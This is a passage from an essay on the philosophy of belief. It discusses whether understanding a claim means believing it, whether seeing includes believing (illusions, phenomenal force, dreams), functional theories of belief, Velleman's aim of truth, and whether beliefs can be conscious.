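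Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found a limit to the effect. They paired faces with statements and told participants which statements were false. Interruption made people misremember false statements as true only when learning that the statement was false told them almost nothing, as with the statement that someone walks barefoot to work, which hardly anyone does. When learning that it was false told them quite a lot, as with the statement that someone owns a television, interruption affected true and false statements equally.

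Mandelbaum replies that people would have to consider a statement before they could tell whether its falsehood would be informative, so informativeness can't determine whether they believe it at first. This is a good argument against one reading of the experiment, but not against the simpler view that people start out neutral and informativeness affects what they store in memory. He also suggests that participants thought for longer about a person without a television, and so remembered the falsehood better. That is plausible, but if better memory explains why the effect vanishes for televisions, worse memory may explain why it appears for twyrins, without any initial belief in either case.

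Later experiments also count against the idea that belief is automatic. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) gave people trivia from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. People who knew this before they started remembered the sources of true and false statements equally well, and better than people who didn't know. Knowing in advance didn't improve memory for the source that was right half the time. If the mind marked only falsehoods, people should have remembered the source of statements they knew were true no better than the source of statements they were unsure about.

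Street and Kingstone (2017) argued that distracted people are undecided and say "true" because they have to give an answer. When participants could answer that they were unsure, the bias towards belief disappeared. The students who learned about twyrins had a "no information" button, but it was meant for sentences that had come without a verdict, so students who had seen a verdict and forgotten which it was had no suitable button.

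As Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out, most of the evidence for Gilbert's theory comes from invented facts. People have no views about twyrins that would stop them believing that one is a doctor. Vorms and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the Hopi experiment with some sentences that were more plausible than others. The bias towards "true" didn't hold for the implausible ones, which interrupted readers tended to treat as false. A follower of Mandelbaum could say that readers had already believed and rejected these sentences in the seconds before the tone. That delay means nobody can rule this out, but it also prevents the original result from supporting him. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, a review of research on disinformation, likewise concludes that people often reject information spontaneously.

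Much as Price said, people often take a claim to be true when they know nothing relevant and are too busy to check it. But they don't seem to do this with every claim they understand.

### Can people catch themselves merely entertaining a thought?

Kriegel objects to Mandelbaum that we can tell by introspection, without experiments, that we sometimes merely entertain a thought. Someone unsure whether ideas are ordered in the same way as things hasn't first believed it and then changed their mind, because they never accepted or rejected the claim.

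Mandelbaum considers the proposition that dogs are made out of paper. A reader who has just understood it will feel quite sure they don't believe it. He answers that people have no direct access to their beliefs, because what makes something a belief is its causal role, which people can't observe by introspection. They infer what they believe from their behaviour and from what seems reasonable. On his view, the reader notices a *judgment* that dogs are not made of paper, but misses the weak, unconscious belief that they are.

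If that belief exists, it should sometimes affect what people do. Mandelbaum says that thinking of a proposition gives people enough confidence in it to affect their behaviour in general, but he accepts that the belief about paper dogs has very little chance of doing so, because a much stronger belief opposes it. He predicts a visible effect in a less silly case, saying that people who had just considered the thought that all dogs carry deadly viruses would probably sweat slightly if they then met some dogs. They might, but people also sweat at horror films, and a frightening idea may be enough to cause this without any belief.

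Kriegel also replies that people can obviously tell some of their attitudes apart from the inside, since nobody who thinks about owning a private jet is confused about whether they have one or would merely like one. He further distinguishes a standing belief, which people may well be unable to observe, from the conscious episode they are observing. Even if that episode always causes an unconscious belief, it doesn't follow that the episode *is* a belief. There would be two states, and the conscious one would be mere entertaining.

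Mandelbaum describes beliefs as the output of a reflex, which fits Kriegel's description of two states better than it fits Spinoza's. It also means that a stream of experience isn't a belief even on his theory, which requires less for belief than any other. Whenever the stream represented a mouse, the person having the experience would immediately believe that there was a mouse. But that belief would be an unconscious state that affects inference and behaviour, and the images and sensations that triggered it would not be part of it.

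## Does seeing already include believing?

Mandelbaum's evidence comes mostly from people who read or hear statements, and sight may be different. Someone who opens the bathroom door and sees a mouse by the bath doesn't seem to think of a mouse first and then accept that it is there. If seeing the mouse already includes believing that it is there, at least one kind of experience crosses the commitment gap without anything added.

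The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that perceiving always includes believing. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he asks readers to attend to what happens when they perceive an object. He expects them to find a conception of the object, an "irresistible conviction and belief" that it exists now, and no reasoning behind that belief. He allows for doubt when a perception is faint, as when someone thinks she sees the first star at dusk or a ship on the horizon. But her doubt is about whether she sees the ship at all, and it ends when the ship comes clearly into view. Reid adds that a judge may suspect a witness of lying but would never listen to a lawyer who argued that people shouldn't trust their eyes.

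On Reid's theory, seeing a mouse includes a belief, but that belief is distinct from the sensations involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception*, he took sensation to be a raw feel that represents nothing. A person could in principle have the same sensations without judging anything, or make the same judgment without the sensations.

### Perceiving as acquiring beliefs

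In the 1960s and 1970s, David Armstrong and George Pitcher tried to explain perceptual experience in terms of belief. The simplest such theory is that having an experience is acquiring a belief through the senses. On this theory, when a woman sees what looks like a shiny red fish in front of her, she acquires the belief that a shiny red fish is there. The theory explains why experiences can be inaccurate, because the belief may be false.

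But suppose she is looking into a mirror and knows that the fish is behind her. It still looks as if there is a fish in front of her, but she doesn't believe there is. Armstrong and Pitcher therefore defended the weaker theory that the experience is a disposition to believe. She would form the belief if she didn't know about the mirror.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for this theory too. A totally deaf man whose neighbour tells him that music is playing next door is disposed to believe it, but he doesn't hear any music. A defender can exclude this case by requiring the disposition to come from the senses. But then it is natural to identify the experience with whatever in the senses *produces* the disposition, and that could represent a fish without any commitment to there being one.

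The weaker theory distinguishes seeing from imagery, because picturing a fish doesn't normally dispose anyone to believe that there is one in front of them. But someone can be disposed to believe something without believing it, so on this theory even a stream of visual experience would not be a belief.

### The lines that still look unequal

The best-known argument that perception does not include belief uses the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two parallel lines have the same length. One has short fins at each end that fold back over the line, like the heads of a double-ended arrow, and the other has fins that spread outwards. The second line looks longer. A woman measures both, finds that each is ten centimetres long, and looks again. The second line still looks longer to her.

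The philosopher Gareth Evans wrote that one line still looks longer "even when we are quite sure that it is not", in a passage quoted in *Intellectualism Refuted* (2014). In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he concluded that perceptual states are *belief-independent*, meaning that a person can be in one whether or not they believe what it represents. The argument needs three premises: the lines look unequal to the woman, she believes that they are equal, and she doesn't also believe that they are unequal. Nearly everyone accepts the first two.

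Evans also thought that describing the look of the lines as an inclination to believe reversed the order of explanation. If the woman feels tempted to think that the lines are unequal, that is because they look unequal. Besides, a psychologist who has measured the figure hundreds of times may feel no temptation, though the lines look as unequal to him as to anyone. Chasid and Weksler disagree in *Belief-like Imaginings and Perceptual (Non-)Assertoricity*. They think that even people who know the illusion remain inclined to believe what they see, and that this inclination appears in their doubts, such as whether someone drew the figure accurately. That describes a newcomer well, but not the psychologist, who no longer has such doubts.

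Kathrin Glüer avoids the conflict by changing what the experience represents. In her view, experiences are beliefs about how things look. The woman believes that the lines *look* unequal and also believes that they are equal, and both beliefs are true. Glüer's main argument for such contents, in *Intentionalism, defeasibility, and justification*, is about evidence. Suppose that a book looks red to someone who then learns that a red light is shining on it. If his experience had the content that the book is red, it would be hard to explain how he could rationally take in that content and end up less than certain of it. If the content is that the book looks red, his uncertainty is easy to explain, because a white book would look the same under a red light, so the book's look supports its being red and its being white equally.

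Glüer's theory explains how someone can reason from an experience without trusting it. But a creature without the concept of looking a certain way can presumably still see. The theory also makes the belief involved in experience much weaker than the one Reid had in mind. On Glüer's view, a person who sees a mouse by the bath thereby believes only that something there looks like a mouse. Sextus's sceptic could agree with that, as he agreed that honey appears sweet. To believe that there is a mouse, the person has to go beyond the experience.

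### Believing that the lines are both equal and unequal

In *Believing in Perceiving*, Quilty-Dunn rejects Evans's third premise. He defends Reid's theory by arguing that the woman has two conflicting beliefs, one of which is that the lines are unequal. He claims only that known illusions don't refute the theory, not that he has proved it.

He first argues that sight produces beliefs automatically, without checking them against what the perceiver already knows. An animal that stopped to consider whether a tiger made sense in these surroundings would be slower to run. It would also need to find the relevant beliefs among all its beliefs, a notoriously difficult problem for designers of artificial intelligence. So if Leah is looking at a green square and becomes convinced that she is hallucinating, her belief that there is a green square should last as long as the sensory states that cause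 it do.

Quilty-Dunn's second step explains why she still says that there isn't one. He distinguishes having a belief from *endorsing* it, which involves attributing it to oneself and being willing to assert and defend it. People have desires that they don't endorse, and he thinks the same is true of beliefs. For example, a woman on the subway may notice herself moving away from someone of another race and realise, with dismay, that she did so because of a racist belief.

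Quilty-Dunn also appeals to experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, but the distracted readers in those experiments may have forgotten which statements were false, whereas the woman with the ruler has forgotten nothing. His other main example comes from Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, who found in 1959 that people thought better of a group if they had gone through an unpleasant initiation to join it. Quilty-Dunn suggests that these people unconsciously reason that the group must be good, because otherwise they would have been stupid to go through the initiation, and they aren't stupid. This may be right, but nobody in the experiment had already concluded that the group was bad. The result is therefore evidence that people reason from beliefs they haven't put into words, not that they reason from appearances they know to be false.

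The woman on the subway is a better parallel, because she rejects the belief but it still affects where she stands. A false belief about the lines should have effects too. Quilty-Dunn says apparently nobody has tested whether people draw inferences from an illusion they know about, and he proposes an experiment. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see a triangle where there are only a few shapes with pieces missing. If they take longer to reject the sentence "There is a triangle in front of me" than people who don't see the illusion, they may be overcoming a belief that there is a triangle. But people are also slow to name the colour of green ink when it spells the word "red", and none of them believes the ink is red. The appearance of a triangle could likewise slow people down without being a belief.

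Quilty-Dunn can reply that a belief doesn't always have its usual effects. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is beer in the fridge may stay at her desk to finish a paper, but she would go to the fridge if nothing else intervened. Similarly, he says, the woman's perceptual state would work like any other belief if she didn't have an opposing belief that she endorses. He uses this point against Jack Lyons, who holds that the same state can be a belief in ordinary cases and stop being one when the perceiver knows about an illusion.

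The beer drinker, though, would still tell a guest where to find a bottle. It is hard to name anything comparable that the woman would do because the lines look unequal. The conditional claim is also true on the rival view that the look of the lines is not a belief but would *cause* one if nothing opposed it. Quilty-Dunn recognises that there should be a further difference. On his theory, seeing an apple can combine directly with a desire for an apple to make someone reach for it. On the rival view, the mind must first form an additional representation. An experiment might detect that extra step, but until then it is possible, but not established, that the woman has two beliefs.

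Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, gives a reason to reject the description. She argues that people must be *able* to revise their beliefs in response to relevant evidence, with their current mental abilities. This requirement is fairly mild, since it allows people to be irrational and only weakly inclined to change their minds. But the woman's overwhelming evidence about the lines has no effect on how they look. She can stop them from looking unequal by shutting her eyes, but that isn't revising anything in light of evidence. Quilty-Dunn would answer that a rule about how people ought to treat their beliefs doesn't settle what their beliefs are. Helton's argument depends on the principle that people are obliged to do only what they are able to do, so he would have to deny either that principle or the obligation to revise beliefs.

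Alex Byrne also accepts that people who know about an illusion have contradictory beliefs, but he starts from knowledge. *The epistemic significance of experience* (Byrne 2015) describes a man who looks over a fence and sees a pink pig in bright sunshine. Most philosophers would say that the man's experience causes his belief that there is a pig. Byrne thinks this view makes it impossible to explain what the experience contributes to the man's knowledge. He proposes that, when all goes well, having the experience is a way of knowing. This is attractive in the pig case, but the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal when they are equal, so it would take a further argument to show that seeing them that way includes believing that they are unequal.

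### Presence without belief

Even if the woman doesn't believe the lines are unequal, she isn't neutral the way someone picturing two unequal lines is. Many philosophers therefore think perceptual experience has its own kind of commitment, which they call *assertoric* or *phenomenal force*. Mohan Matthen describes looking down at his hands as he types. The keyboard seems really there, whereas a keyboard he only visualises doesn't. In a passage that Chasid and Weksler quote, Susanna Siegel and Nicholas Silins similarly contrast seeing a black dot with visualising one, wondering whether there is one, or feeling a pang of desire for one.

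Ordinary belief doesn't include this sense of presence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* describes perceived objects as "present to the mind" in a way that the objects of belief and thought are not. If the woman with the ruler doesn't believe that the lines differ, their apparent difference is still present to her. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome likewise experience hallucinations as present without believing them. A stream of experience could therefore have presence without belief.

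Edmund Husserl had described a similar kind of commitment in *Ideas* (1913). He held that in ordinary perception a person *posits* the object, meaning that she takes it to exist. She can also have the object before her in a *neutralised* way, in which she neither takes it to exist nor denies that it exists, and doesn't even suppose that it does for the sake of argument. His example is Dürer's engraving of a knight riding beside Death and the Devil. Someone holding the print posits the sheet of paper. She also sees small colourless figures, but takes them neither to exist nor not to exist.

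Husserl distinguished neutralising from imagining. A person can imagine herself imagining a mouse, and so on without limit, but once she has withdrawn all commitment from an experience, there is none left to withdraw. The neutralised state resembles what Kriegel calls entertaining, except that it can be sensory. But the engraving doesn't show that the same experience could occur both with and without positing, because seeing a knight in a print isn't much like seeing a knight.

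Chasid and Weksler offer a closer comparison. John looks in a mirror and sees a spot on his nose. He moves his head and sees that the spot is on the glass. He then moves back so that it appears on his nose again, and pretends that he has a spot. The light, the angle and the way things look are the same as at first, but according to Chasid and Weksler he now has at most a very slight inclination to believe what he sees. They think his imagining removes the inclination by changing the experience itself. Knowing the truth wouldn't be enough, since people who know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal are still inclined to believe that they differ. If Chasid and Weksler are right, two streams of experience could have the same sensory qualia and represent the same things, but differ in commitment. However, the second time, John may see the spot on the glass and only imagine it on his nose, in which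 case the two experiences have different contents.

Dominic Gregory (2024), in *Perception, force, and content*, doubts that force and content can be separated in this way. People can believe that Sheffield is hilly, deny it or merely suppose it. But someone trying to say exactly how a thing looks to her now may only be able to say that it looks like *that*, and it is hard to separate what she means by "that" from the thing's seeming to be there. Gregory proposes that some perceptual contents are *inherently presentational*, meaning that a person can't be in a state with such a content unless things seem to her to be that way.

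Gregory explains how this could be so by comparison with names. Barbara Cartland and Marcus Belfrey were the same author, but someone might believe Cartland was an author without believing Belfrey was. On Frege's view, the two beliefs have different contents because they pick her out in different ways. Gregory suggests that the content of an experience likewise depends on the way the scene is given as actually present. A person who visualised the scene could then represent much the same things, but with different content. He argues that this would explain certain limits on what people can represent in visual imagery.

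Gregory's proposal is the perceptual counterpart of Hanks's claim that no thought has a neutral content. A stream of visual experience would carry some commitment simply because of what it represented. But that commitment consists in things *seeming* to be so, and the lines still seem unequal to the woman who has measured them. Unless Quilty-Dunn is right about her, building force into the content of an experience doesn't make the experience a belief.

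Other philosophers locate the force outside the sensory experience. Teng argues in *The Epistemic Insignificance of Phenomenal Force* that it is a separate, *metacognitive* state, meaning a state about the person's own mental processes. That fits Dijkstra and colleagues' work on reality judgments, in which people may misjudge whether an experience comes from the world. In *Is phenomenal force sufficient for immediate perceptual justification?*, Teng also uses experiments on perception and imagination to argue that imaginings can have this force. If so, force doesn't even reliably distinguish a sequence of things seen from a sequence of things imagined.

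### Seemings and rational appraisal

Some recent philosophers divide a visual experience into a sensation and a *seeming*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) illustrates this with an expert bird-watcher and a novice looking at a northern bobwhite, a kind of quail. They have the same sensation of colours and shapes, but it seems only to the expert that a bobwhite is there. This view is Reid's theory with the belief replaced by something weaker, so it can account for the woman with the ruler, who believes the lines are equal even though they seem unequal to her.

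The seeming, however, isn't sensory. Chris Tucker, who defends this theory, thinks that someone with no visual consciousness could in principle have a seeming. On this theory, even the weaker commitment belongs to a state that accompanies the stream of sensory qualia, not to the stream itself.

Siegel brings experience closer to belief in another way, by arguing in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017) that experiences themselves can be rational or irrational. In her best-known example, Jill fears without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When she sees him, her fear makes his neutral face look angry. If she then takes his face as evidence that he is angry, she is supporting her fear with an experience that the fear caused. Rosenhagen (2018), in *Experience and Belief*, raises the same problem, that false and irrational beliefs might distort an experience which then appears to confirm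 them. Siegel's solution is that Jill's experience gives her less reason to believe Jack is angry than a normal experience would, because of how it came about.

The usual view is that nobody can be irrational just because of how things look to them. *Intellectualism Refuted* quotes Sean Kelly, who says that perceptions are not "rationally revisable" and so are not subject to the norms that apply to belief. The Müller-Lyer lines support him, since it would be absurd to criticise the woman because one line looks longer to her. Siegel can agree about the lines, because nothing the woman believes or fears makes them look that way. But Siegel has to show that the fault in Jill's case lies in the experience, and not only in the fear that produced it or in Jill's decision to trust her eyes. Showing this would establish that beliefs aren't the only states open to this kind of criticism, but not that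 Jill's experience is a belief.

### Dreams

Dreams are like sight in that the dreamer usually takes the scene to be real, and like imagery in that nothing around her corresponds to it. If perceptual experience includes belief, and dreaming is enough like perceiving, then a dream of a tiger includes the belief that a tiger is there. Quilty-Dunn thinks this belief can persist even when the dreamer knows she is dreaming, and that it may explain why the nightmare still frightens her.

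Ernest Sosa took the opposite view in *Dreams and Philosophy* (2005), arguing that to dream is to imagine. Someone who dreams that a tiger is chasing him believes in the tiger only *in the dream*, as a character in a story might. One advantage of Sosa's view is that someone who believes he lives in Oxford can keep that belief while dreaming that he lives in Rome. If dreams included real beliefs, he would often hold contradictory beliefs while dreaming.

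The dreamer's failure to run from the tiger doesn't support Sosa's view, because the brain normally paralyses most of the body's muscles during the sleep in which most vivid dreams occur. In people with REM sleep behaviour disorder this paralysis fails, and some of them punch and kick at attackers they are dreaming about. Their movements don't prove that they believe in the attackers, since they may be acting out something they imagine, as children do when they play at fighting.

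## Is belief a matter of what a state does?

A dreamer may be in a state that would make her run from the tiger if her muscles weren't paralysed. Many philosophers think that believing something consists in this kind of readiness to act, reason and feel in certain ways. On their view, no inner event counts as a belief because of how it feels, and a functional role closes the commitment gap.

A thing can be ready to respond in a certain way even while nothing is happening to it. A rubber band in a drawer is elastic because it would spring back if someone stretched it. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*, and Price points out in the Gifford Lectures that dispositions needn't last long. Sealing wax is sticky while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards. Similarly, a motorist on a hot afternoon may believe for a second or two that there is a pool of water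 on the road before realising it is a mirage.

In "The Nature of Believing" (1932–3), R. B. Braithwaite gave the simplest formula for belief. Someone believes a proposition if they entertain it and are disposed to act as if it were true. Price explains why they must entertain it. For centuries people acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were healthy, but they could not believe this because nobody yet had the concept of a vitamin.

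In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), Frank Ramsey allowed that a chicken could be said to believe a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous, meaning only that unpleasant experiences have taught it to leave such caterpillars alone. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle gave a much longer list of what a believer is ready to do. Someone who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, but also warns other people, objects when they say it is safe, draws conclusions, shudders and imagines accidents.

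### The same image on two days

On Monday, a woman in a windowless office daydreams about rain in the street outside. She imagines the shining pavement and the sound of drops on car roofs, but she has no idea what the weather is like. On Tuesday, just after a colleague comes in wearing a wet coat, she has an identical image and believes that it is raining.

On Monday she may picture the washing on her balcony getting soaked, but she does nothing, because the soaked washing is part of the daydream. On Tuesday she concludes that the washing really is getting wet and phones her neighbour. Price says in the Gifford Lectures that belief *spreads* from a proposition to its consequences, weakening if they are only probable. For example, someone in the Lake District who is sure that heavy rain will last all day may think the brook will probably be impassable by evening. He will be somewhat surprised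 if he can still cross it, but astonished if the rain stops at lunchtime.

If the woman leaves the office at five o'clock on Monday and finds a dry pavement and a blue sky, nothing seems odd to her. On Tuesday she has brought her umbrella, and the same sight makes her stop, look up and wonder what happened to her colleague's coat.

According to the functional theory, these differences *are* the difference between the daydream and the belief. A defender of inner assent would say that they are only effects of the belief, and that something extra happened in her mind when she pictured the rain on Tuesday. But suppose the extra event had happened on Monday and had no effect, so that she drew no conclusion about her washing, left the umbrella behind and wasn't surprised by the blue sky. It is hard to see why anyone would call that a belief. This is a strong reason to think that belief needs some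 such effects, though it doesn't follow that belief is nothing more than a readiness to have them.

### Sentences in a box

Philosophers who compare the mind to a computer often put the theory in terms of inner sentences. They think people reason with these sentences, and that someone believes it is raining when a sentence with that meaning is in their "belief box", a phrase Stephen Schiffer introduced in 1981. A sentence is in the box if the mind stores it in response to perception and reasoning, combines it with other stored sentences to reach conclusions, and uses it to work out how to get what the person wants. The box stands for this role, not a place in the brain. The same sentence in the desire box would be a wish for rain. Van Leeuwen's *The Motivational Role of Belief* describes how Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich added a "possible world box" for imagination, where the woman's Monday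 thought would belong.

On this version, a single stored item causes her call to the neighbour, her surprise and her taking the umbrella. That explains why these tend to occur together, and why they all stop once she learns that it isn't raining. Ryle had no such explanation, because he didn't think the skater's many reactions had a single underlying cause. But people seem to believe far more than they could have stored. Daniel Dennett's example is that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats. Most people would say they have believed this for years, though they have probably never thought about it. A defender of the belief box has to answer that, until the question came up, they were ready to form the belief but didn't yet have it.

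### Beliefs need desires to produce actions

Taking an umbrella shows that someone believes it is raining only if she wants to stay dry. A woman who enjoys getting wet would leave it behind even if she believed it was raining. Price imagines a man who says he believes that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture, then strikes a match in a cellar that smells of gas. His action suggests that he didn't believe it if he wanted to go on living, but that he did if he wanted to blow up the house for the insurance money. What a person does also depends on his other beliefs. Someone can firmly believe that toadstools are poisonous and still eat one for breakfast because he takes it for a mushroom.

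"Acting as if it were true" is therefore difficult to explain. If it means acting as someone would who believed it, Braithwaite's formula is circular. If it means acting in a way that suits the facts, the man who ate the toadstool didn't believe that toadstools were poisonous. Price tries to avoid this problem by using Ramsey's stock of premises, and says that a believer is disposed to draw on the proposition in working out what to do. But people who use a premise in earnest, and not just for the sake of argument, come to believe the conclusion, and Price notices that this seems to make the account circular again.

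David Lewis's solution, in "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), is to define all the mental terms at once. He compares this to a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill the victim, and describes what each did, including their dealings with one another. His listeners then know what it takes to be X without being told who X is.

A very short story of this kind about the mind might go as follows. There are two states, B and D. The sight of rain or of wet coats tends to cause B, and the sight of a dry street tends to remove it. Being cold and wet tends to cause D. B and D together tend to make a person pick up an umbrella, while neither does so alone. To believe that it is raining is to be in B, and to want to stay dry is to be in D. The definition of each mentions the other, but the story itself uses neither the word "believe"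 nor the word "want". (The method also comes from Ramsey, who devised it for the terms of scientific theories.)

Lewis's method removes the circularity, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can give an account of what belief does that is true of all believers and of nothing else. A believer may have very strange desires, and a state that is not belief may have some of the same effects as belief.

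### Saying one thing and doing another

Price describes a man who says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, yet repeatedly plays bridge until half past one before a heavy day. People are inclined to say that he doesn't really believe it. But someone who strikes a match in a gas-filled cellar may have believed in the danger all along and panicked. Someone who thinks beliefs are dispositions can answer that a fragile glass wrapped in foam doesn't break when dropped, and that panic can likewise keep a belief from showing. This answer is convincing for a single moment of panic, but much less so for the bridge player, who is calm and does the same thing every week.

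In other cases, a person consistently says one thing and does another. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* gives the example of an elite player who makes sincere but incorrect statements about how to play her sport. A cricketer might insist that a batter should watch the ball all the way onto the bat, while her own eyes jump ahead to where it will bounce. Either some beliefs don't show up in what people say, or some of the states that guide their actions aren't beliefs.

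Price calls belief a *multiform* disposition, which shows itself in action, hope, fear, doubt, surprise, inference and assent. He therefore stops looking for a single test. He still thinks that people assent to things, and that assenting may start a belief or express one they already have, but he treats it as one symptom of belief among others. Someone with an unconscious belief has most of the other symptoms, but answers "No, of course not" when asked whether he believes it.

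This theory can explain the case of King Canute, who ordered the tide to go back. His courtiers had said that he ruled the sea, and he acted as if they were right to show that they were wrong. The order is compatible with either belief, but someone who thought he ruled the sea would have been astonished when the tide kept coming in. The theory also allows for beliefs that people never act on. Price believed that a land bridge once joined Dover to the Continent. He had never had reason to act on this belief, but he would presumably have been surprised to hear a geologist deny it.

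A drawback of the theory is that nothing settles exactly how many of these dispositions a person needs to have a belief. The cricketer has some of the dispositions of someone who believes what she says and some of someone who believes the opposite. A defender of the theory can accept that the cricketer's case has no clear answer, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

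### Pretending to be an elephant

In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), the philosopher David Velleman argued that beliefs can't be defined by what they make people do, because imagining can make people do the same things. His example is a child who imagines being an elephant and hangs his arm like a trunk over a chair, pretending to drink from a pail of water. Many philosophers would say the child wants to behave like an elephant and believes that elephants drink this way. Velleman thinks this explanation makes the child far too calculating, like an adult planning an impersonation. It also fails to explain why children are better than adults at pretending, although they are worse at telling fact from fiction.

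*Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, lists several of Velleman's other cases. In one, a man alone in a room tells off his absent boss over a report. In another, from Hume, a man hangs high above the ground in an iron cage. He knows the cage is secure, but he imagines falling and clings to the bars. This case is the hardest to explain away, because he isn't playing a game and doesn't want to act like someone who is falling.

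An obvious objection is that adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table stay in their seats. Velleman answers that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the effect of imagining one. But if beliefs and imaginings have the same power to motivate people, he can't easily explain why the belief so regularly determines what they do.

O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, replies that the child's imagining moves him only with the help of beliefs. He could daydream about an elephant on the plains of Africa without moving at all. To act the scene out, he has to believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach. O'Brien adds that if she believed she was an elephant, she would look for ways to resign from her job and tell her family. Imagining it gives her no such motives. *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social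 and collective) action* (2026) argues that the objection that beliefs help produce the action still applies to every recent theory on which imagination motivates action.

Nichols and Stich go further and deny that imaginings ever guide action directly. On their theory, a pretender forms a belief about what would happen if the pretence were true, and wants to behave similarly. Van Leeuwen finds this implausible. He can pretend to be a student who shoots a professor over a bad grade, using a pen as the gun, but he has never believed that he would shoot anyone over a grade.

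In Van Leeuwen's own theory, imaginings also guide action, but beliefs determine when people act on what they imagine, and imaginings don't do the same for beliefs. When he was in third grade, he and his friend Chris were fighting imaginary monsters in a muddy field, using sticks as swords. Chris shouted that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. "No, I'm really stuck," said Chris. Van Leeuwen forgot about the monsters and went to pull Chris's boot out of the mud. His imaginings had guided what he did with the stick, but only while he believed that they were playing.

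This answers Velleman's main case well, and the answer is still functional, since it distinguishes belief by its role in controlling action. It fits the man in the cage less well, because he clings to the bars without believing that he is playing. Van Leeuwen could say that clinging is more like a reflex than a choice. But he would then have to distinguish the actions that beliefs control from the movements that fear can produce on its own.

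### Getting it right

Velleman concluded that a belief needs the aim of truth as well as the power to motivate people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* observes that there is something wrong with believing that snow is black, but not with imagining it. According to Velleman, someone who believes a proposition regards it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. This aim may be the person's own intention, as when a detective tries to find out who committed a crime. More often it belongs to a part of the mind that evolution or training has designed to keep track of the facts. Wishful thinking may also influence a belief, provided that evidence does too.

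The Harvard handout gives counterexamples. If a history teacher asks a class to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible, the students try to imagine only what really happened, but imagining it accurately isn't believing it. Sight is a more serious problem, since it presumably evolved to represent things as they are. If being designed for accuracy were enough for belief, the woman with the ruler would believe that the Müller-Lyer lines were unequal just because they look unequal to her. Velleman could reply that the lines can look unequal to her without her regarding them as unequal, but he would then need to explain what it is to regard something as true, which in his theory is a readiness to act.

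Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, later added a *standard of correctness*. They observe that someone deliberating about whether to believe that it is raining finds she can answer only by asking whether it is raining, whereas the weather doesn't settle whether to *imagine* that it is raining. They explain this difference by saying that the concept of belief includes the rule that a belief is correct only if it is true. The influence of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because wishes also influence beliefs, but she considers only the weather when she deliberates.

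Their argument applies to people who have the concept of belief and use it to deliberate. Ramsey's chicken doesn't, and most of what people believe doesn't come from deliberation. It is also hard to find a standard of correctness in a list of causes and effects. But a functionalist might derive one from what beliefs are for, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high is faulty because someone made it to show the temperature.

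A functional theory can include most of what Velleman wanted. *Aiming at Truth* raises the possibility of combining what belief motivates with how it is formed. The woman in the office believed it was raining because of her colleague's coat, and she would have stopped believing it if she had seen a dry street. Her daydream didn't depend on the coat and could have continued in bright sunshine. Helton remarks that many philosophers treat this sensitivity to evidence as an obvious requirement and rarely argue for it. Lewis's account already allowed for it, because a functional role includes a state's causes as well as its effects, so Velleman's elephant example refutes only theories that define belief by its effects on action alone.

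### Believing that one believes

If belief is a disposition, a functionalist still has to explain what happens when someone consciously assents. D. H. Mellor proposed in "Conscious Belief" (1978) that to assent to something is to believe that one believes it. A man crossing a street is guided by beliefs about the traffic without assenting to them. On Mellor's account, he assents to one of these beliefs if he comes to believe that he has it.

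Mellor's account avoids the regress that defeats attempts to turn a thought into a belief by adding "it is true", because Mellor's second belief is itself a disposition, which the man can have without first assenting to it. The account can also explain why people sometimes assent to things they don't believe. Schwitzgebel describes a man who sincerely assents to the equality of women and men but keeps being surprised by clever women. On Mellor's account, this man may be wrong about his own beliefs.

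Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, thinks that nobody can have a belief without knowing it. He argues that anyone who believes something can honestly assert it, and that anyone who can do that can also say that she believes it, without looking for evidence. If so, every belief would be accompanied by a second belief, that one has the first, and this second belief could not be what makes only some beliefs conscious. Marcus would have to deny that the man in the street believes anything about the traffic that he couldn't assert. He would also have to reject Price's example of an unconscious believer, who sincerely denies what his behaviour suggests he believes.

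Tim Crane has a different objection to Mellor in *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*. A belief about one's own beliefs lasts as long as other beliefs do. Price believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, and presumably also believed that he believed it, even when he was asleep. So the second belief can't explain why he was conscious of the first on one particular afternoon.

Crane concludes that no belief is a conscious event. People need beliefs for later use, so a belief has to last while they think about something else. A creature that took things to be so only while it was perceiving them would have to relearn every fact each time. A conscious event ends when attention moves on, so in Crane's view "occurrent belief" isn't belief. He points out that nobody talks about "occurrent knowledge". When people speak of conscious beliefs, they mean *judgments*, which are events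 in which someone makes up their mind or brings to mind what they already believe.

If Crane is right, a stream of experience can't be a belief, whatever it represents and however it feels. But he accepts that there are conscious judgments, and most of philosophers' questions about occurrent beliefs can be asked about judgments instead. His argument also doesn't rule out a lasting state that is conscious only some of the time, as a lamp exists all day but is lit only in the evening. Crane would say that only the episode of thinking about the belief is conscious. The disagreement is partly about which of these to call a "belief".

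His point about later use is stronger. Suppose the woman in the office pictured the rain for three seconds at two o'clock and took her umbrella at five. The image was long gone by then, so some other, lasting state must have kept the belief in existence. On Crane's view, that state, rather than the image, guided her when she left.

### Believers who cannot act

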